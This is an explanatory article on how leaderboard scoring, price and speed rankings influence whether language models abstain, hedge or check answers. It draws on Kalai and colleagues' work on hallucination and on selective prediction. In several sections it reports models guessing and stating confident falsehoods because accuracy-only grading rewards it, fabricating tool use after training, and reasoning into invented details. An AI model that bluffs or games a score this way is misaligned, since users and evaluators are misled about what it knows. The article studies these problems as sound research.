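# How cost, speed and accuracy leaderboards affect whether AI models abstain, hedge or check their answers

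## What do leaderboards measure, and what can a model do besides answer?

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a common measure. The measure may be the share of test questions a model answers correctly, the votes of people who compare two models' answers, or the price and speed of the service. Many of the tests used for leaderboards have accuracy-only scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Critics suspect that this scoring encourages developers to build models that guess, and that rankings by price and speed make models less likely to check their answers before responding.

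### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user asks what year the fossil collector Mary Anning died. The correct answer is 1847. A model can just reply "1847". It can hedge, which means giving an answer with words or a number that express doubt about it, such as "Probably 1847, but I'm not certain". It can abstain, which means declining to give an answer because it may well be wrong, and reply "I don't know". Or it can verify its answer, which means doing extra work to test it before replying, such as looking up the date, making a second attempt or running code.

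A safety refusal differs from an abstention because the model declines when the answer could help someone do harm, even though it may know the answer. The two can look alike, and in everyday talk people call both refusing, but a developer could easily make a model abstain more and refuse less. Here, "refusal" always means a safety refusal.

The cost of the four replies depends mainly on their length. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access usually charge by the token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page covers a model OpenAI released in September 2026. It lists a price of $50 per million output tokens and a speed of about 46 tokens a second on the default setting. The table below applies those rates to the four replies, using round token counts for illustration.

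| Reply | Output tokens | Charge | Writing time | Accuracy-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1847" | 5 | 0.025 cents | 0.1 s | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| "Probably 1847, but I'm not certain" | 15 | 0.075 cents | 0.3 s | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 0.025 cents | 0.1 s | 0 |
| "1847", after 1,000 tokens of checking | 1,005 | 5 cents | 22 s | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |

Actual bills are higher because many models write hidden working text even before an easy answer, and a web search brings in pages that the customer pays for as input. Abstaining is not always cheap. A model that searches, finds nothing reliable and then replies "I don't know" incurs the full cost of verification and still scores zero.

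When only accuracy is scored, a bare answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so even a one-in-ten guess is worth making. If wrong answers lose points, answering scores better than abstaining only when *p* is above a certain level, called the answer threshold. Hedging leaves the expected score at *p* if the grader looks only at the date. Verification can raise *p*. If a search lifts it from 0.5 to 0.9, the check adds 0.4 points on average. Accuracy-only scoring therefore gives developers a reason to suppress abstention but also to encourage checking. If leaderboards discourage checking, the cause must be their price and speed columns.

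### What the price and speed columns count

Artificial Analysis, the company behind those figures, compares several hundred models on its website, and its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines most of the terms. Price per token is the charge for each unit of text, usually quoted per million tokens, with separate rates for what the model reads and what it writes. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Models split text into tokens differently, and prices generally refer to each model's own tokens, so the same price buys slightly different amounts of text from different models.

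Artificial Analysis blends a model's token rates into one price by assuming that, of every ten tokens, seven are stored text from earlier requests, two are fresh input and one is output. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 90% discount on stored text, so the model's blended price is 0.7 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50, or $7.70. Artificial Analysis uses the same mix for every model, regardless of how much the model writes.

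Latency, or delay, also has several definitions. Time to first token is the time between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, says this delay determines how responsive an interactive service feels, regardless of the reply's length. But some models send their reasoning to the user before the answer, so the measurement ends when the first piece of reasoning arrives. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning. Output speed is the number of tokens received per second, including reasoning tokens. Since 3 November 2026, the company has calculated it over the full duration of the request, including the initial wait, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

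Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much text a model generates in working out an answer. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, all at the same price per token. These were its results in late November 2026, by which time OpenAI had already launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Time to first answer token | Time per task | Output tokens, whole Index | Output speed (tokens/s) |
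|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.07 s | 3.1 min | 10.3 million | 49 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 5.91 s | 6.6 min | 18.2 million | 46 |
| High | 55 | 36.70 s | 8.0 min | 25.6 million | 48 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 96.50 s | 9.4 min | 32.3 million | 47 |
| Max | 57 | 200.35 s | 19.2 min | 54.3 million | 45 |

The Intelligence Index is the company's combined score over a set of tests. Raising effort from high to max adds two points, but the model produces about twice as much text and the wait is more than five times as long. Some of the extra text is presumably verification and some is longer working, but the token counts don't separate them. The waits are averages over prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so a one-line question about Mary Anning should get an answer sooner.

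Unlike the token price, cost per task measures the total charge for completing one test task, including hidden reasoning. It averages $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra at max effort, on tasks that are mostly long pieces of office work, programming and science. Artificial Analysis (2026) began reporting it for every model in June. The same month, it found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, without promotional pricing, would cost more per task than the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

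### Fixed tests, votes and price tables

On a fixed test, every model gets the same questions and a grader marks the replies. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, or another language model that compares the reply with a reference answer. Artificial Analysis combines nine such tests in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The tests fall into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One test, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, makes up 10% of the index and is scored only on accuracy.

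Another, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 knowledge questions. Accuracy on it makes up 10% of the Index. A further 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If it had abstained on all 40, the rate would be zero and its accuracy would still be 60%. In the company's summary of its scoring rules, that 5% is the only part of the Index that explicitly distinguishes a wrong answer from an abstention.

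Voting leaderboards have no answer key. On the best-known one, Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

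so a model with twice the strength of its opponent should win two votes in three. The ratings are the strengths that best fit all the votes. Correctness matters only so far as voters notice it. Somebody who has no idea when Mary Anning died has little reason to prefer "1847" to an equally confident "1846".

Small changes can alter the top rankings in both designs. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which reordering the answer options on a fixed test shifted the rankings substantially, and others in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which model led a voting leaderboard.

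Price and speed tables measure the service rather than the replies. They often cover endpoints as well as models. An endpoint is one company's hosted copy of a model, which customers call over the internet, and a model can have several. Three providers sell access to GPT-6 Astra, for example. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (High) vs. Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* lists output prices of $20 and $25 per million tokens, speeds of 89 and 82 tokens a second, and waits of 16 and 36 seconds for the first word of the answer. The table doesn't show what either model did during the wait. Models that lead on one measure seldom lead on the others. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Claude Opus 5 first for intelligence, Mercury 2 for output speed, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for latency and Devstral 2 for price.

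Some tables show both accuracy and cost. Princeton University hosts one called HAL for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using software tools. Its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* includes the hard version of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The model scored 42% for $153 with one set of supporting software and 31% for $112 with another. HAL also marks whether a model offers the best available trade-off between accuracy and cost on each test, which Claude Opus 4.5 did not on this one.

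### Who runs the tables and who reads them

Leaderboard operators work with some of the companies they rank. Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Sonnet 5 before its release, and Arena shares anonymized voting data with model developers. Artificial Analysis also forbids hosting companies from detecting its test traffic and serving it with faster hardware or a different version of the model, and it runs extra accounts to catch violations. It evidently thinks a good position is valuable enough that companies might cheat to get it, though the rule isn't evidence that any have.

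Artificial Analysis says its audience is "millions of users and organizations" and presents its front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, as a guide to choosing a model and provider. The three charts at the top show intelligence, speed and cost per task. Journalists also report the rankings as news. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* put the model's rank and its cost, less than half that of its rivals, in the headline, and mentioned a 38-point drop in hallucination rate further down.

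Developers also advertise their scores, but the people who choose models seem to treat them cautiously. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in academia, industry or policy, or had decided against using them. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and many product teams built private tests closer to their own work. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited largely through one Canadian university. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of peers, and seven wanted leaderboards to show costs. Both samples are small, and neither consists of the corporate buyers whose contracts matter most to developers, but they give reason not to assume that a higher rank sells a model.

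### From a score to a model's behaviour

The claim that leaderboards make models guess, or stop them checking their answers, depends on three steps. A good score has to bring a developer sales or prestige. The hope of those rewards has to change how the developer trains the model or configures the product. That change then has to affect how the model handles ordinary users' questions. Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail even if the others hold.

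The best numbers on sales concern price, and they differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 10% price cut brings slightly more than 10% extra use. *State of AI* (2026) studies traffic on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many different models, and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But the OpenRouter figure comes from comparing different models, and more expensive models are often better. That would make use look less sensitive to price even if every customer cared about price, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when one developer cuts the price of one model. Neither estimate measures whether customers reward a model for abstaining when it should.

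Prestige is harder to measure. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight academics. Those who study language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. Staff at AI companies may well feel this pressure more strongly, but interviews with eight academics cannot establish that.

The boldest claim about training comes from a leaderboard operator, LMArena, which tells its voters that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". This may well be true, but LMArena has an interest in saying so because it depends on those voters' unpaid work, and it doesn't identify any specific training decision. Better evidence would be developers' own accounts of what they optimised, or a change in models that follows a change in scoring and has no other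 obvious cause.

Even a documented change in training wouldn't show how a model behaves in use, because the model can run on different settings on the leaderboard and in the product. GPT-6 Astra gets its best score, 57, at max effort, where it takes about 200 seconds to start answering. At the default setting, it scores 52 and starts in about 6 seconds. A company would also have reasons to ship a model that answers quickly and checks little even if there were no leaderboards, because long replies use more of the provider's computing power, and users dislike waiting and may dislike "I don't know".

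## When does a scoring rule make guessing pay?

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores on average

*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*),

while abstaining scores 0. Answering is the better choice when that expression is positive, which means when

*p* > *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

This *t* is the answer threshold. Under accuracy-only scoring, *L* and *t* are both 0. The table compares accuracy-only scoring with three penalties, showing the average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and for one that is 80% likely.

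| Penalty *L* | Answer threshold *t* | Average score at *p* = 60% | Average score at *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right about the year Mary Anning died should answer if a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3, even though its chance of being right is the same in both cases.

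A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. With 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is again 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the two schemes rank models identically.

The average score for answering can also be written as (1 + *L*) × (*p* − *t*), which shows how much is at stake on each question. Under accuracy-only scoring it is *p*, so the incentive to guess is much stronger when the model has a hunch than when it is inventing an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, guessing gains fewer than three points on average. Over a thousand questions where the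 model has a hunch with a one-in-three chance of being right, it gains about 333.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked it out for pattern-recognition systems, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the standard reference. Chow's system finds the most probable label for an input and rejects the input if that label's probability is below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized relative to rejections.

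El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's solution assumes the underlying probabilities are fully known. A language model has only its own estimates. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when a mistake loses 3 points, and its score will fall by 0.6 points per question on average. A penalty therefore makes abstention worthwhile only for a reasonably calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right.

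### What one accuracy figure hides

Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer only when they are confident enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk (often called selective risk), the share of those answers that are wrong.

Imagine that a model answers ten questions with confidences of 98, 95, 91, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30, 20 and 11%. The fifth answer and the last three are wrong, and the other six are right. The confidences add up to exactly six right answers, so on average the model is well calibrated. This is what happens if it keeps only the answers above each threshold:

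| Answers above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 60% | 17% | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 0 | 6 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Along the curve, the model's knowledge stays the same and only how often it abstains changes. If the model learns more facts or gets better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, the curve moves down.

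Accuracy equals coverage × (1 − selective risk), so it can't distinguish these cases. In the table, accuracy drops from 60% to 30% as the model's answers become more trustworthy. In the second row, the model scores 50% with five right answers and one wrong one. A model that answered all ten questions and got five wrong would also score 50%, but someone who relied on its answers would be misled five times instead of once.

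A model can avoid many errors just by abstaining when its confidence is low. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) added a threshold to trained image classifiers, so that they labelled an image only when their highest output score was above it. One network got about 6.5% of images wrong on CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of picture. With the threshold set for a 1% error rate, it labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder set, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while labelling almost 60% of the images. An answer there counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

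As the penalty for a mistake grows, the confidence threshold for answering approaches 100%, and a useful model can end up answering very few questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some simple classifiers and some kinds of data, a system that must guarantee no errors has to reject every input.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are derived from them.

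| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Score per 100 questions, *L* = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, *L* = 1 | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points. With a penalty of 1 point per mistake, which gives the net score, it trails by 47. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per mistake puts GPT-5-thinking-mini first.

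Both models score below zero at *L* = 1, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would beat them. To beat that program, a model must get more than 50% of its attempted answers right, which is the threshold at *L* = 1. These models get 46% and 24% right.

The table doesn't show how much of o4-mini's lead comes from guessing, because the two models may also differ in knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of guessing in a second run, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature*. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini (their name for the model) got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. They then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%,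 putting it ahead of o4-mini, whose accuracy barely moved, at 20.2%.

In the same figures, when GPT-5-mini abstained less, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. Abstaining on those questions was the right choice for any user who would mind a mistake even slightly, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.8 points.

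A penalty for wrong answers can also produce odd rankings. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) re-scored eight models from 2024 on their published SimpleQA results. GPT-4o was second on accuracy, with 38% right, but sixth at *L* = 1, just behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted a quarter of the questions and got 5% of the total right. At *L* = 2, where the confidence threshold for answering is about 67%, Claude 3 Sonnet came first with 6% right, and o1-preview, the most accurate of the eight, dropped to fifth. Abstaining on every question would have beaten all eight models at both penalties. On a test this hard, a stiff penalty mostly ranks models by how few questions they attempt, which is of little use to someone choosing a model.

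### Why Kalai and colleagues blame the grading

The *Nature* paper revises *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, which appeared in September 2025. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Their argument covers both where these errors come from and why they persist.

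The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and they would arise even if all of that text were true. The model can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the text gives the date once or never, the model has little basis for choosing it over the 364 wrong ones, but it has still learned that a date belongs after "was born on".

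Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the language model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff and an error otherwise. They prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the classifier's misclassification rate on an even mix of valid statements and errors, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. A model that can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones will therefore generate some that are wrong.

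"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

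This doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. The theorem applies to a model whose probabilities roughly match those of its training text. It doesn't cover a model that always replies "I don't know", which would make no errors but would be useless at predicting text. Developers train their models further after pretraining and can teach them to abstain. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says there is no reason in principle why this later training couldn't bring hallucinations down to zero.

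Kalai and colleagues think models still guess when unsure because of how developers grade them. Under accuracy-only scoring, abstaining is never the best reply. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change that, since guessing still beats abstaining when the search fails. Kalai and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that always admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical one that guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on every test graded only on accuracy, so a developer who picks the more accurate version will pick it. That developer will also tend to reject methods that reduce errors by making a model abstain, such as having it answer twice and withhold answers that disagree.

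### How popular tests treat "I don't know"

This matters in practice only if accuracy-only scoring is the norm. To check, Kalai and colleagues looked at four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Two combined existing tests, and the other two each had their own test. After removing duplicates, the researchers examined how each of the ten remaining tests scores an abstention.

| Leaderboard | Tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
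|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Some on WildBench, none on the others |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's Last Exam | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" may still score lower than a bluff, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

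Automatic grading can add to the reward for bluffing, because a grader may accept a wrong answer but will not mark an abstention correct. Several of the ten tests use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers to mathematical problems, particularly when the answers are long.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. But accuracy is its primary measure, and calibration error is a poor substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that got every question wrong would have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

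The ten tests are a selection of famous ones, so the count isn't a share of all tests. HELM alone contains hundreds, and some of them credit abstention. One, a test of social bias, has many questions where the correct choice is that the answer can't be known, but it is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not the one HELM's website lists first. The count also includes tests where abstention hardly arises. IFEval, for example, asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, which gives a model little reason to reply "I don't know".

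Still, the pattern is hard to dispute for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ravikumar found that four older, widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model that knows nothing can expect to score 25% by picking at random. The main change since the review is that Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate a small weight in its Intelligence Index.

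### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, a test question that states how the grader will score wrong answers and abstentions. With a penalty of one point, the question might end with a note that right answers earn a point and wrong answers lose one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy scoring, the note would be an instruction to make a best guess, as in the second SimpleQA run.

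They have two reasons for telling the model. One is that the right penalty depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could be dangerous, so developers would never agree on a single penalty for every question. The other is that a hidden penalty forces a trade-off. A model tuned to answer at 50% confidence will do badly if the grader has a 90% threshold in mind, and a model tuned to 90% will look timid on an accuracy test. If the question states the threshold, the same model can do well at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing at several thresholds, and in their own trials models did generally abstain more as the stated threshold rose. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* paper uses 3.)

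OpenAI argues that adding a good hallucination test without changing the existing tests would have little effect, because hundreds of them score only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with another bad habit, opening too many replies with "Certainly". A single test can be enough to stop that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, whereas learning to abstain lowers its scores on nearly all of them. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index also reported that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

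They therefore propose adding open rubrics to the main tests, including programming tests such as SWE-bench. A developer could then make a model more willing to abstain without lowering its leaderboard rank, because the model would still follow a rubric's instruction to guess. The SimpleQA run supports this for one pair of models, since GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on plain accuracy once the question included a request to guess.

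Open rubrics don't test how a model behaves when nobody states a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one, which makes ordinary test questions more like real use. A developer could train a model to abstain whenever a question mentions a penalty and to guess the rest of the time. The model would do well on every open-rubric test but still guess when a person simply asked when Mary Anning died. So some tests without a stated rubric would have to penalise errors too, which brings back the argument over how large the penalty should be. Open rubrics also sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, with no category for a hedged answer such as "Probably 1847".

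### Does rewarding guesses on a test train models to guess?

The arithmetic shows which behaviour a test favours, but developers don't have to train on leaderboard scores. A company can penalise wrong answers in training even if public tests don't.

Ravikumar distinguishes three places where scoring could have an effect: the reward a model receives in training, the choice between models based on test scores, and a company's decisions about its product. Public tests most directly affect the choice between models. They affect training only when a developer also trains models on them or on similar problems.

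Kalai and colleagues are confident that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, including when selecting data, architectures and algorithms. Their evidence is mostly about what companies publish. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same four and others. Companies evidently want to look good on these tests, but a company could choose a model for other reasons and then report its scores. The paper doesn't describe a developer turning down a more careful version because its accuracy was lower. Authors who have worked at OpenAI may well have seen such decisions, but without a documented case, the link between scores and the choice of model is plausible rather than established.

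There is better evidence that accuracy-style rewards in training make models guess. Ravikumar cites experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who trained models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The training problems involved no software tools, but afterwards the models were more likely to make up the use of tools that weren't available. Ravikumar also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, though they compared only two pairs of models.

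These results concern the training reward, which a developer might choose without considering any leaderboard. Checking whether a final number matches the answer key takes little compute and is easy to automate, which is a good reason to score both public tests and private training that way. If convenience explains both, changing the leaderboards would not change training unless developers decided to change their rewards too.

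Raters' preferences are another possible cause. Many developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, usually through a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. A model trained this way could learn to sound confident even if every public test penalised mistakes.

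The strongest objection to Kalai and colleagues is that developers have already made models abstain more without waiting for the tests to change. Ravikumar, who supports reform, also considers it the strongest, and accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made measurable progress by training for honesty. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA table showed the model was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini, and then advertised the drop in errors.

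Ravikumar answers that training for honesty works where a model can recognise that it is unsure, and conjectures that it does little where the model is wrong but confident. Ravikumar says that an error rate below 10% on a demanding test of unanswerable questions, achieved without any change to scoring, would count against the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is right, it gives only modest support to the case against leaderboards. Unlike accuracy-only scoring, a penalty for errors would lower a developer's score more for a confident error than for an abstention, but the developer would still need a way to find those errors.

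The objection does rule out the claim that accuracy-only tests prevent developers from building models that abstain, but it leaves the weaker claim that abstaining lowers a model's score on these tests. Abstaining lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.8 points, and OpenAI accepted that loss. SimpleQA is a narrow test of obscure facts, though, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they have refused to give up as much accuracy on the tests they feature in their announcements.

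## How do price and speed rankings count a model that checks its work?

OpenAI gave up some accuracy when it released a model that abstained more. A developer whose model checks its answers also accepts a tradeoff, because the extra text raises costs and slows replies, but only some rankings show this. If GPT-6 Astra generates 1,000 tokens to check the date before it replies "1847", the reply costs about 200 times as much as it would without the check, but the price per token listed in a table stays the same.

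### Token price against cost per task

Artificial Analysis notes that a model that reasons at greater length will cost more per task than a rival with the same token prices.

A model's token price and the total cost of running it can change by quite different amounts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), OpenAI doubled its token prices between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens, so the total cost rose by only about 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Anthropic charged the same token prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as for its predecessor, but the new model used 35–40% more tokens.

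A model with a lower token price can cost more to use. Claude Sonnet 5 is listed at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, but at max effort Sonnet cost $2.29 per task, about 15% more than Opus. Artificial Analysis attributes the increase entirely to the number of tokens. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 launched in August 2026 at $2 and $6, at least 60% below GPT-5.6 Sol's prices at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But at low effort, Grok cost $0.48 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

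Output speed also leaves out the time a model spends checking its work before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)*, GPT-5.6 Sol produces 102 tokens a second and Grok 4.5 produces 60. But GPT-5.6 Sol takes 97 seconds to deliver a complete answer, about 92 of them before the first word appears, while Grok 4.5 takes 19. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore rank ahead of Grok 4.5 on output speed but behind it on time to a complete answer.

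These waits vary between measurements. Another Artificial Analysis page lists 46 seconds to the first word for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, half the figure above. The same page lists 1.9 seconds with reasoning switched off, so the setting affects the wait much more than the difference between measurements does. For Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis reports 2.8 seconds at low effort and 23 seconds at max, with the same token prices at all five effort levels.

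For longer jobs, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports time per task. In June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes per task at max effort and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.4, because Sonnet wrote more. The company described the measure as the time a model spends generating text. If so, it leaves out time spent waiting for a search or a test program to finish, and understates the delay from such checks.

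### What extra effort buys

Effort settings now make a large difference to both scores and bills. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these figures in October, when it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Effort | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 57 | $6.24 |
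| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 55 | $1.27 |

Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to max effort adds 23 points for $9.06 a task, or about 39 cents a point. GPT-6.1 Sol scores close to the same for about an eighth of the cost, so high cost does not reliably indicate careful work.

Some of the extra effort is verification, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Claude Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at max effort as at low effort. It may have used some of the extra turns to recheck the totals in a spreadsheet, and others to read more documents or write a longer draft.

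Checking raises a model's Index score when it lets the model fix a mistake. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test that makes up 15% of the Index, gives zero to any attempt that fails one of its blocking checks. Terminal-Bench-Science, another 15%, counts a task as passed only if every test passes. A model that runs its code before submitting it can find and fix bugs that could fail these tests, but this also raises its cost.

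Extra reasoning is much less useful for recalling facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models three sets of factual questions without a search engine. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but got about the same share of questions right.

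Several models also made more mistakes as they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Zhao and colleagues found that 95% of its new errors were on questions where it had abstained at lower effort. In one example, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, with invented supporting details, and the answer was wrong. On average, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Much of the additional reasoning therefore came after the model had first produced the wrong answer, and it evidently didn't work as a check.

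Two of the 14 models made fewer mistakes with more reasoning, mainly because they abstained more. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became abstentions rather than right answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that this limit is expected, because a model cannot gain new information about an arbitrary fact by thinking about it. It can only make better use of what it has already learned, which may include recognising that it doesn't know.

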